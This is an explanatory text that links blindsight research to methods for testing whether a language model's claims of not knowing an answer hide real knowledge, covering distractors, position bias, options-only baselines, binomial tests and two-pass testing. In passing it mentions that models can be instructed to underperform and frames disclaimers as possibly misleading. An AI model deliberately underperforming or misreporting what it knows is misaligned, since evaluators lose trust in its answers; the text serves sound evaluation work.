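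The analogy answers the result with the lowest criterion well, since that criterion put nearly every trial in the "seen" category. It is less helpful with the bias-free comparison, because scales measure weight whatever anyone means by "overweight", but nobody has a measure of awareness that is independent of what people report. A bias-free measure removes any difference that comes only from where people place their criterion. That is right if the placement is arbitrary, but if it partly reflects what people experience, Balsdon and Azzopardi removed some of what they were looking for. Their result shows that relative blindsight depends on the criterion, which Peters and colleagues accept, but not what kind of criterion it is. Peters and colleagues also acknowledge that the original effect was small and that Lau and Passingham did not monitor the timing carefully, and Lau's laboratory now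 uses other methods.

Magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex can also imitate blindsight. Boyer and colleagues (2005) found that people who received it could often name the orientation or colour of a target they had just denied being aware of. Here too, people may have been aware of the target but too cautious to say so. Peters, Fesi and colleagues (2017), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection*, therefore tested such stimulation with a method that does not depend on a person's criterion for reporting awareness. They reported that the stimulation impaired introspection, which is evidence that caution does not always fully explain the denials.

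### One weak signal and a high standard

Phillips thinks that caution fully explains why blindsight patients deny seeing. He argues that they have one poor but conscious signal and a high standard for calling anything seen. If so, patients should start to acknowledge some vision when the experimenter lowers that standard. With the standard held fixed, they should report awareness more often in the conditions where they perform better.

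For the first prediction, Phillips cites an experiment by Stoerig and Barth (2001), who flashed a bright white spot at many places in GY's blind field. GY hardly pressed a button when told to press it if he saw something, but he pressed it for spots over much of the same area when told to press if he was *aware* of something. Weiskrantz had described a similar patient, EY, whose blind region almost disappeared when the question was about awareness. If these extra responses followed spots and not blanks, the patients had some usable evidence even when they originally answered "no".

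Finer response scales can have the same effect. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested SL, a woman with complete damage to the left V1. She labelled each answer "seen" or "guessed" in one experiment and used four levels of experience in another. Phillips reports that her "guessed" answers corresponded to both "no experience" and "weak experience" on the longer scale, and that she was no better than chance when she reported no experience. Michel and Lau reply that she was at chance in four of the five tasks but reported awareness more than half the time. Being at chance on the "no experience" trials of those four tasks proves little, so Phillips's argument depends mostly on the fifth.

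Phillips's second prediction fits most of the results of a motion experiment by Zeki and ffytche (1998), in which GY judged direction in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks, he either reported awareness and did well or reported none and performed at chance. But in a cluster of blocks, he reported no awareness and still performed significantly above chance. Phillips has to explain these blocks by a temporary rise in GY's criterion, and mentions boredom or a wish to meet the experimenters' expectations as possible causes. Either is possible, but the scores don't favor one over the other.

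Phillips thinks GY often denies having conscious vision on his blind side because it is very unlike normal vision. GY compares a moving target to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and he once asked if he could rate his awareness at "minus one or minus two", which makes little sense unless some of what he calls unawareness is very faint awareness. He also seems to have no colour vision on that side. In experiments by Alexander and Cowey, he told red from blue on 92% of trials when a patch appeared while his eyes were open, but on only 48% when it was there before he opened them, so he was apparently relying on its sudden appearance. A person with only such impressions might reasonably say that he sees nothing, particularly if he has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood.

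Phillips applies the same idea to a task that other researchers took as proof of unconscious vision. Persaud and Cowey (2008) showed GY a striped patch above or below the middle of his blind field and told him to name the location where it was *not*. At high contrast, he named the patch's actual location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when they asked him for that location (64%). *The nature of blindsight* describes his score on the reversed task as chance, but on Phillips's figures he was right only 38% of the time. Persaud and Cowey argued that he would have avoided the patch's location if he had been conscious of the patch. Phillips thinks that GY may have picked whichever location gave the stronger impression and reversed his choice only when he was sure he had seen something, which would seldom happen if his standard for "seen" was high.

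### Equal performance, unequal reports

Michel and Lau accept that patients have some experience of some stimuli, especially fast and bright ones. They base their case on faint, static or slow-moving stimuli, and on a comparison between the two halves of GY's visual field. Persaud and colleagues (2011) showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could tell stimuli apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side.

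If the evidence for a target had the same normal distribution on both sides, the criterion would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations higher on the blind side to produce these percentages. That is close to the shift between GY's yes-no and forced-choice criteria, so it isn't impossible. But Michel and Lau doubt that anyone could maintain two criteria so far apart. They cite work in which normal observers had trouble using different criteria at different places and were slow to change them. They also note that GY was equally willing to bet on his answers on both sides, which makes general caution on the blind side an unlikely explanation.

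Phillips anticipated this comparison in his article. He writes that equal scores do not mean equal vision, because a colour-blind driver can identify a red traffic light by its position as accurately as someone who sees the colour. If GY's experience differs between the two fields, his standard for calling it "awareness" may differ too. Michel and Lau respond that GY's reports also change within the blind field, sometimes when only the position of the stimulus changes, without a matching change in performance. Saying that the experience becomes less visual in just those places seems ad hoc to them unless something else changes as well.

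They also argue that a patient could not identify which stimulus appeared from a vague sense of something happening. They suggest that patients may learn to notice side effects of processing, such as their own eye movements, and so know that a target appeared without consciously knowing what it was. But a vague sense may be more useful than they allow. GY said he could tell red from green because red gave him a stronger feeling, and DB had used the strength of a feeling in the same way. With only two options, a difference in strength is enough to pick one, although neither man could have described the colour from it.

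The most general disagreement is about what a criterion is. Michel and Lau propose that people have a *perceptual criterion* as well as a response criterion. Cells that respond to elephants are sometimes active when no elephant is present, yet people do not have faint experiences of elephants all day. On this view, activity below the perceptual criterion produces no experience, however willing the person is to say "yes". Blindsight patients would have a very high perceptual criterion, and would usually set their response criterion near it because people naturally report what they see.

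Michel and Lau support this with experiments in which a change in perception seems to have moved the criterion. Jin and Glickfeld (2019), for example, used light to control cells in the V1 of mice and shifted the animals' criterion in either direction with little effect on sensitivity. The changes came unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have adjusted their strategy. This is good evidence that c can change for reasons other than willingness to respond, but it does not show that GY's c is high for such a reason.

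Phillips gives two answers in the article that Michel and Lau were criticising. The first is that a single signal with a single criterion explains the patients' behaviour more simply. This argument is weaker if experiments on other people and animals already require two criteria, as he partly concedes. His second answer is better. Patients' reports change with the wording of the question and the choice of scale, which should affect what patients are willing to say more than what they experience. Michel and Lau can reply that the new wording changes only the response criterion, not the experience, but they must then explain what the extra reports are about, which is why the learned side effects matter to them.

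Phillips's view best fits GY's results with moving targets, where a change of criterion is enough to explain the measurements, and the patients who acknowledge more when the question changes. It fits less well with DB's superior detection on the blind side and with reports that vary from place to place while performance stays the same. The reverse is roughly true of Michel and Lau's view. *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, a commentary published on Phillips's website, argues that improved measures cannot settle the matter unless researchers first agree on how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

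### A criterion left over from before the damage

In *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition*, Ko and Lau (2012) suggest that patients are so cautious because the brain still uses a criterion suited to the stronger signals it received before the damage.

Suppose, for example, that a target used to produce evidence with a mean of 4, while blanks have a mean of 0. With a neutral criterion of 2, the person detected almost 98% of targets. After the damage, the same target produces evidence with a mean of only 1. If the criterion stays at 2, the person says "yes" to 16% of targets and 2% of blanks. Sensitivity has fallen from 4 to 1 and c has risen from 0 to 1.5, although the person has not become more reluctant to say "yes". They would still answer correctly on 76% of forced-choice trials.

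Ko and Lau also simulated an observer that learns its criterion by a simple rule. After a sudden and severe loss of sensitivity, the criterion kept fluctuating instead of settling at the best value. This did not happen after a gradual loss. A single mechanism might therefore explain both GY's caution and his disagreement between tasks, and researchers could test this explanation in patients who lost their vision slowly.

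Phillips questions the model's learning rule and suspects that the results depend a good deal on a fix the modellers added for cases where the criterion became infinite or undefined. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys were biased towards "yes" on the damaged side, the opposite of what a leftover high criterion predicts, though rewards during testing may have taught them this bias. The model also doesn't settle which side of the debate is right. *Deflating inflation* criticises Ko and Lau for assuming, without argument, that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. A leftover criterion could just as well affect only what a patient says, and Phillips considers the model compatible with his view.

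### Choosing a comparison

To test whether caution explains a denial, a tester can copy Azzopardi and Cowey's design, including the controls. For a language model, the tester could take facts that the model says it doesn't know and ask about each one twice, once as a yes-no question with a true or false answer filled in ("Was the botanist born in this town?") and once as a choice between the true answer and a false one. Facts that the model states willingly but sometimes gets wrong can serve as the control, like the good field in blindsight. If the √2 rule holds for the control facts and fails for the disclaimed ones, a fixed criterion doesn't explain the denials. Without the control facts, the failure might only mean that the rule doesn't suit this kind of question.

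If the tasks give consistent results, as they did for GY's moving targets, a strict standard is enough to explain the disclaimers. If they don't, the tester can check whether the standard shifts by repeating the yes-no questions in a different order and seeing whether each answer depends on earlier ones.

Matching performance rules out only differences in forced-choice sensitivity. Suppose a model has a forced-choice d′ of 1 on both chemistry and history, but disclaims 60% of the chemistry questions and 10% of the history questions. Its forced-choice sensitivity can't explain the difference in disclaimers. But the model might reach the same d′ by slightly favoring the right answer on every chemistry question and by knowing a few history facts well. Sensitivity can also match in forced-choice tests but differ in yes-no tests. Michel and Lau concede this about GY's two visual fields, where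 Persaud and colleagues had matched how well he told stimuli apart but not how well he detected them.

Even a match on both tasks would not show what sets the criterion. Changing the payoffs helps, because if an observer disclaims less when wrong answers carry no penalty, its earlier disclaimers were at least partly withheld guesses. If the disclaimers do not change, payoffs may not affect the criterion, or the change in payoffs may have been too small. Bias-free measures cannot distinguish these cases because they leave out the criterion. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* warns that many common procedures classify perception as unconscious too rarely, and a tester who treats every difference in criterion as mere caution risks the same mistake.

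## Writing forced-choice questions and testing the score against chance

For a language model, the effective chance level depends on how the tester writes the options, orders them and reads the answers. It is often well above the nominal chance level.

### Choosing the options

A guesser scores lower when there are more options, so a tester needs fewer questions to detect real knowledge. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs roughly 620 questions with two options, 220 with four or 85 with ten. These figures assume a guesser is equally likely to pick any option. If the model can rule out five of the ten options, it is guessing among only five.

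A good wrong option is as appealing as the right one to someone who doesn't know the answer. For the botanist's birthplace, the four towns should be in the same country, have similar sizes and be older than the botanist. In *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues audited twelve popular tests, partly by checking them against 19 rules from education research on exam writing. The rules include having exactly one right answer, plausible wrong ones and options that all fit the grammar of the question. In HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short passage, every question broke at least two rules.

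Options should also be of the same kind. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, describe a science question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as the options. A Gemini model that saw only these options picked the correct answer, the car engine, on the grounds that the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked a wrong option.

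The tester can use the right answers to other questions as wrong options. Each town is then the birthplace of some botanist on the test, so nothing about a town by itself marks it as wrong. The tester should put each question in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model could rule out towns it has already chosen.

Language models can write wrong options quickly, but those options may contain clues to the right answer. MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects, has four options per question. MMLU-Pro is a harder version with ten options, the extra wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where nominal chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where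 nominal chance is 10%.

*SciCustom* (2026) tested for such clues by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified question without the scientific context. The model's accuracy fell to 22%, close to chance.

A model that writes whole questions also tends to put the right answer in certain positions. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models often put it at A and Gemini models at B or C, and nearly all the models put it at D too rarely. The tester should therefore shuffle the options afterwards and make sure the right answer appears equally often in each position.

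### Reading the answer

The simplest way to record a choice is to tell the model to reply with a letter and save what it prints. Some replies will contain no letter, because the model declines again or writes something else, and the tester needs to decide beforehand how to score them. If they count as wrong, a model that declines 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 80 will get about 20 right, so its chance level drops from 25% to about 20%. Replacing each missing answer with a random letter keeps chance at 25%.

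A second method uses the probabilities the model calculates before it writes anything. A language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability, so the tester can compare those of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and take the highest. This always produces an answer and shows how strongly the model leans towards each option.

A model trained for conversation may be about to begin its reply with "I" or "The", which leaves very little probability for the four letters to share. The most probable letter may then not be the one the model would have printed. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 30% on MMLU by letter probability, not far above chance, and 51% by its printed answers. A Mistral model of the same size scored about 53% by both methods. *My Answer is C* (2024) questions the reliability of letter probabilities, especially where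 a refusal is likely, as is common in a test of disclaimers. These were small models from early 2024, but a tester can check any model by comparing the two methods and adding up the probability that the four letters receive.

In the third method, the tester adds each option to the question separately and calculates how probable the model finds its text, so the model never sees a list of options. Longer options have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so testers usually take the logarithm of the probability and divide it by the number of tokens or characters. This kind of scoring is still in standard use, for example in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of everyday knowledge in several languages.

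In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) scored 22 models by the probability they gave to each option's letter and by the probability they gave to its text. The models averaged 64% by letter and 40% by text on MMLU, but 34% by letter and 71% by text on HellaSwag. An MMLU question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list, whereas HellaSwag's options are continuations of a text, which language models learn to produce. Someone who used only letters on HellaSwag might conclude that the models knew very little.

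Text scoring favors famous towns over obscure ones, because their names are more likely to appear in text, whatever the question. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) measured this effect by scoring the options without the question. A tester can do the same and count how often the highest-scoring town is the right answer.

The model prints its disclaimer, so the most natural forced answer to compare with it is the letter the model prints. The other methods can supplement this one, but the tester should choose the main method in advance, because trying three and reporting the best score could raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to as much as about 14%, depending on how the three are related.

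### Favourite positions

Language models often prefer some answer positions to others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* by putting the right answer at A on every MMLU question, then at B, then at C and then at D. They tested models with and without five example questions at the start, and with and without an instruction to think step by step. With examples and no reasoning, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 57 percentage points lower when the right answer was at B than when it was at A. Without examples, its largest gap between any two positions was 15 points, or 5 points if it reasoned first. For the much larger GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, the gap was between about 2 and 8 points in all four versions. Models were often more biased in languages other than English. GPT-5.2, for example, had a gap of 21 points in Chinese, compared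 with 4 in English under the same instructions.

Position bias is likely to be larger on questions that a model says it can't answer than on MMLU as a whole, which includes many questions it can answer. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelled Korean sentence among up to 100. When the other sentences were easy, most models showed little preference for any position. When they were harder, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the error was there.

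Putting the right answer in each position equally often solves part of the problem. Suppose a model's choices don't depend on what the options say, and it picks A, B, C and D at rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. It scores 10% if the right answer is always at A and 40% if it is always at D. Because the four rates add up to 100%, the average score over the four placements is 25%, whatever the model's preferences. An average above 25% means that the content of the options influenced the choice.

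Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used this method on 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, giving the models the options but not the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65% when it was at D, which shows a strong preference for the last position. Its average was 36%, above the 25% expected by chance, so it was also using the content of the options. Amazon's Nova Pro had a milder preference and averaged 27%, which was not significantly above chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference and averaged 50%.

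Running every question in all four placements takes four times as many queries, and a single run is usually enough if the positions are balanced. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), scores from one such run were very close to the average of four. The extra runs show how strong the position preference is, which matters because balancing corrects the chance level but doesn't recover the correct answers lost to the preference. On Ovcharov's questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time. A model with a preference this strong will score close to 25% on a balanced test even if it has much of the relevant knowledge. Instructions to underperform can also make a model favor one position.

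A statistical model can estimate the positional preference instead. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted one to the answers of 189 language models to separate each model's ability from its positional preference and from what it falls back on when questions are hard. Fitting such a model requires far more data than a test of one model's disclaimers would normally produce.

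### Answering without the question

Even with balanced positions, a model may be able to choose the right option without reading the question. In an *options-only* test, the tester hides the question and asks the model to choose from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four language models on three multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points.

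Later work has found high scores for stronger models and for models with special training:

| Test | Model | Nominal chance | Score without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | GPT-5 | 25% | 56% |
| Ukrainian exam for judges | GPT-5.6 | 25% | 52% |
| Ukrainian exam for judges | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 49% |
| MMLU | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 10% | 41% |
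| SuperGPQA (graduate level) | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | Qwen3-4B, trained on options | 50% | 83% |

The ARC score comes from the study with the car engine, the exam scores from Ovcharov, and the rest from Chandak and colleagues. Comparing a score on the judges' exam with nominal chance would be misleading. If GPT-5.6 said "I don't know" to every question on that exam and then picked the right option for 50% of them, it would be doing no better than it could with the questions hidden.

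In Ovcharov's exam, such clues can come from the wording of the options. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone, and the right option is "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong option has "various" instead of "minor", which is not the law's wording, so someone who knows the law could spot the genuine phrase without seeing the question. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the options' wording identified the right one for only 13% of questions, so the right options are not simply recognisable as quotations. Options-only scores were at chance on another law exam, LEXam, where the options are expressions such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, so legal subject matter isn't the cause either.

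Removing the questions that one model can guess from the options may leave clues that another model can use. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and rejected any question that it got right five or more times. This left 8,128 of 11,990 questions. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20% on this set and GPT-5.6 scored 52%, the figure in the table. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that filtering also left clues in a reading test called QuALITY. Removing the questions that models could answer without the passage eliminated half the test, but a model not used in the filtering still scored 33% on the rest, against a nominal 25%.

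Filtering with the model under test causes the opposite problem. It keeps questions on which that model's initial guess is wrong, so its chance level drops below 25%, as Haiku's did. A tester who still compares the score with 25% will miss some residual competence.

### Does options-only success count as knowledge?

Models that choose correctly without seeing the question are partly using the skill that the test was meant to measure. In the study with the car engine, the researchers read the models' written reasoning and found that the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements and tried to work out the hidden question. On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time when it picked the right option and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of hidden medical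 questions from four options. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone but fail to reconstruct it.

This matters a lot for a test of general science or law, where subtracting the whole options-only score would remove some real knowledge. It matters less for a test of single facts. A model shown only four Swedish towns may infer that the question is about a birthplace, but it has no information about whose, so any success must come from clues in the options.

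Models may also ignore these clues when they are given the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, gave 12 models 820 questions designed to detect reliance on the clues, and found that none of the models relied on them. But those models could answer many of the questions without the clues. A model that has just said it does not know the answer may be more likely to use them.

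### Estimating the effective chance level

The most direct estimate is an options-only run on the disclaimed questions. The tester should keep the same option orders and the same way of reading answers, and should use the model under test because Ovcharov's results differ so much between models. Ovcharov also calculated the score each model would get from its positional preference alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 28.7%, because the right answer was at A more often than elsewhere. The model scored 29.2% without the question, so the content of the options contributed almost nothing.

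An options-only run can miss some clues. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues just asked it to choose, compared with 41% after training, so a plain request may not reveal every clue in the options. An options-only run also can't detect clues that depend on the question and the options together. For example, if the botanist has a Swedish surname and only one town is in Sweden, the surname points to that town, but the run leaves the surname out.

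Questions about invented facts can reveal this second kind of clue. The tester makes up botanists, writes questions about them in the same way as for the real botanists, and sees how often the model picks the "right" town. The model can't know the answers, so any score reliably above 25% comes from clues. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a set of invented documents and questions for studying what models learn in training. Larger models scored above the nominal chance level on these questions before training on any of the documents.

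*Shared Imagination* (2024) had models answer each other's questions about imaginary concepts and found that they tend to make things up in similar ways. If a model invents the botanist's birthplace, another model may pick it as the most natural choice, and the baseline will be too high. It is better to draw the birthplace at random and then write the wrong options around it by the usual method.

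The third approach is to give the real questions to a model that never saw the material, perhaps because its training ended before publication. Ovcharov used GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end in October 2023, on exam questions that appeared in July 2024. With the questions hidden, it scored only about one percentage point more than its positional preference alone would produce. GPT-4o is also a weaker model than GPT-5.6 and may be worse at using clues, so this result does not show that GPT-5.6 had memorised the exam. The comparison model should be about as capable as the model under test, but such a model may not exist.

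If the estimates disagree, the tester can use the highest plausible one. A score that beats it is strong evidence of knowledge, although a model with only a little knowledge may then fail the test.

### The exact binomial test

Once the tester has a chance level g, the exact binomial test gives the probability that a guesser would do at least as well as the model. For k or more right answers out of n, it is

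P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) gⁱ (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n questions are right. On 100 questions with g = 25%, a guesser gets 32 or more right 6.9% of the time and 33 or more right 4.5% of the time. A model therefore needs at least 33 right answers to be significantly above chance at the one-sided 5% level. If one option is always easy to rule out, g is one third and the model needs 42.

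A test of 100 questions easily detects a large effect, such as the imagined model's 55%, but it often misses a small one. A model whose true accuracy is 30% will reach 33 right answers only about 29% of the time. The approximate number of questions needed to detect an accuracy p, with an 80% chance of success, is

n = [(1.645 √(g(1 − g)) + 0.842 √(p(1 − p))) / (p − g)]²

For p = 30% and g = 25%, this is about 480.

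The formula treats g as known, but an options-only score is itself uncertain. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 disclaimed questions right with the question visible and 30 right with it hidden. If the chance level were exactly 30%, 40 right answers would be significant (p = 0.02). A fairer test uses only the questions that the model got right in one run but not the other. Suppose there are 40 of these, 25 right only with the question visible and 15 right only with it hidden. If seeing the question made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to be right in either run, and 25 or more would be right with the question visible about 8% of the time, so the result is no longer significant.

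### Related questions

The binomial test also assumes that the answers are independent of each other. This is true if a model picks letters at random, but real guesses often share a source. For example, a model might pick Uppsala whenever a question asks where a Swedish botanist came from, and so get a whole group of questions right or wrong together.

Suppose the 100 questions consist of five about each of 20 botanists, and answers about the same botanist have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, so the test is only as informative as 56 independent questions. The model would need about 35 or 36 right answers instead of 33. The tester can avoid this problem by asking one question per botanist, or account for it by calculating a score for each botanist and treating the 20 scores as the data.

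Asking a question again with its options reordered does not create a new question either. Lee and Son ran 1,000 trials for each of their 30 misspelled sentences, and accuracy varied much more between sentences than between trials. Their 30,000 trials measured accuracy very precisely for those 30 sentences, but much less precisely for Korean spelling errors in general. For the same reason, Ovcharov calculated his margins of error from the 400 questions, not the 1,600 answers.

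### When the score is not significant

A score that is not significantly above chance does not show that the model was ignorant. With 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 30% will fail to score significantly above chance more than two times out of three. Confirming a model's claim that it doesn't know the answers requires a different test.

An *equivalence test* starts from the smallest effect that would matter. The tester might decide that an accuracy of 30% or more would make the disclaimers misleading, and then check whether the score is significantly below 30%. On 100 questions, passing requires 22 or fewer right answers, which a pure guesser would get only 29% of the time. The tester would need about 500 questions to give a guesser an 80% chance of passing. A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, such as 20%, because an observer can score below chance by avoiding answers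 it knows are right. Checking both limits takes even more questions.

A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the score. Suppose a model gets 28 of 100 right. If the alternative to guessing is an accuracy anywhere between 25% and 100%, the Bayes factor is about 7 to 1 in favour of guessing, because most accuracies in that range would predict a much higher score. If the alternative is an accuracy between 25% and 35%, the Bayes factor is about 1 to 1, so the score does not favour either hypothesis. The same score can therefore be evidence against extensive knowledge without being evidence for or against slight knowledge, so the tester should choose the alternative before seeing the score.

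### Correcting for guessing

A significant score still includes lucky guesses. To estimate how much a model knows, suppose that it knows a share k of the answers and always gets those right. It guesses on the rest and is right with probability g. Its accuracy is then p = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

The result depends heavily on g. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions that it has disclaimed:

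- With a chance level of 25%, it knows (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20% of the answers.
- If it can always rule out one option, chance is 33% and it knows (0.40 − 0.33)/0.67 = 10%.
- If it can always rule out two, chance is 50% and the formula gives −20%, so the score is no evidence of knowledge.

A negative estimate is also a reason to question the chance level. On 100 questions, a model that guessed between two options would get 40 or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so a model with a score that low probably wasn't ruling out two options on every question. Its wrong answers provide a direct check, because a model that recognises that one town was founded too late should almost never choose that town.

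The formula assumes that knowledge is all or none. Cor and Sood state this assumption for their model of survey answers in *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, where a person either knows the answer or guesses and "there is no partial knowledge". The formula gives 40% for the model that picked the right town for 55 of 100 botanists. This is correct if the model knew 40 answers outright, but not if it only slightly favoured the right town on every question.

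Changing the number of options helps tell these two cases apart. If knowledge is all or none, the corrected score should stay the same, because extra wrong options affect only the guesses. If evidence is graded, the corrected score should fall, because each extra option is another chance for a wrong answer to look better than the right one. In Lee and Son's harder condition, the corrected score of EXAONE-4.0-32B fell from 75% with four sentences to 13% with 100, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 98% to 86%. Some of EXAONE's drop came from a growing preference for early positions. Lee and Son also tested lists padded to the same length and concluded that text length was not the main cause. The results suggest that the models often had partial knowledge of the errors, which the corrected four-option score had counted as full knowledge.

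Another way to measure partial knowledge is to let the model cross out options until it is unsure. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends this *elimination scoring*, among other methods from education, to discourage guessing. A model that could reliably cross out two wrong towns, but not choose between the other two, would be right to say that it did not know the birthplace, but it would still score about 50% when forced to choose.

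## Asking the same questions with and without permission to decline

In a *two-pass test*, the tester asks a model the same questions twice, first with permission to decline and then without it. The first pass identifies the questions the model declines. The second produces a forced answer to every question, so the tester can score the ones the model declined.

### Running the two passes

The tester starts by writing down what counts as a disclaimer. "I don't know" clearly does, but a model might also reply "I'm not certain, but probably Uppsala", or refuse because it mistakes the question for a request for personal details. A workable rule is to count any reply that names a specific town as an answer, however much it hedges. Refusals for safety or privacy reasons need their own category because they don't express ignorance. If the questions are multiple-choice, adding "I don't know" as an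 option avoids most of these judgements. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, used open questions and told models to reply "UNANSWERED" when they declined. A second model graded the other replies as right, wrong or not attempted, which caught models that declined in their own words.

The permission pass comes next, and its wording strongly affects how often a model declines. Pan and colleagues tried four versions, ranging from an instruction to answer only if confident to one that described the model as very cautious and preferring to decline. Each version came with ten example questions, zero to six of which showed a refusal. For the five models they compared, the gap between a model's highest and lowest refusal rates was on average about as large as its mean rate. A model that declined 40% of questions on average might range from 20% to 60%. The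 tester should therefore fix the wording in advance and report it with the results.

In the forced pass, the tester asks every question again, including those the model answered willingly, and changes only the permission to decline. Suppose a model takes a test of 400 four-option questions about botanists:

| First pass | Questions | Right in first pass | Right in forced pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 240 | 206 (86%) | 204 (85%) |
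| Declined | 160 | – | 64 (40%) |

If the effective chance level is 25%, guessing would get about 40 of the 160 declined questions right, so 64 correct answers are strong evidence of residual competence. The model did about equally well in both passes on the questions it had answered when allowed to decline, so the forced instructions probably did not harm its performance. If its score on those questions had dropped to 60%, its 40% score on the declined questions would probably underestimate its competence.

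Scoring the declined questions separately is more informative than comparing total scores, because a model that knew nothing about those questions would still appear to improve when forced to answer. In this example, the total rises from 206 to 268, but guessing alone would have added about 40 right answers.

The order of the passes matters if the observer remembers the first one. Someone who has just said "I don't know" may want to seem consistent, or may have kept thinking about the question. A language model that can see its earlier disclaimer in the same conversation may repeat it, or may treat the second request as a sign that its first reply was wrong. Asking each question in a new conversation on each pass prevents both. The tester should run the two passes close together, because a company may update a model without changing its name. The model should also have the same opportunity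 to reason before replying in both passes. Otherwise, a better score in the forced pass might come only from extra reasoning.

With fresh conversations, a model's disclaimer and forced answer come from separate attempts at the question, whereas DB's reports and forced answers could concern the same flash of light. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so a model may decline a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Asking each question ten times in each pass gives a rate of declining and a rate of correct forced answers. Turning the randomness off takes fewer runs but hides this variation, because a model with a 51% chance of declining will then look as if it always declines.

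Some models decline even when the instructions forbid it. The tester can retry a fixed number of times, replace any answers still missing with random letters, and report how many were missing. Dropping the missing answers could inflate the score, because the model may have kept declining the questions it knew least about. For example, if a model declined 100 four-option questions when allowed to, then answers 80 of them in the forced pass and gets 30 right, dropping the other 20 gives a score of 37.5%, compared with an average of 35% when random letters fill the gaps.

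### Recall, recognition and willingness

The imagined model that said "I don't know" to 100 questions about botanists and then picked 55 of the right towns did not take a proper two-pass test. At first, it had to come up with the name of a town and was free to decline. Then it saw four towns and had to choose one. It may have been unwilling to give answers that it could produce, or it may have recognised names that it could not produce. Telling these apart requires up to four versions of each question:

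| | May decline | Must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Free recall | Forced recall |
| Options shown | Free choice | Forced choice |

Moving across a row changes only whether the model may decline, and moving down a column changes only whether it sees the options. The botanist test changed both at once by going from free recall to forced choice, so its result mixes the two effects.

In *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience* (1965), the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, he had them say whether they felt they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. People chose the right answer more often when they had felt they would recognise it, so this *feeling of knowing* was partly accurate. They had also been right to say that they could not recall the answer, so a tester would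 have been wrong to treat every correct choice as evidence that someone had withheld an answer.

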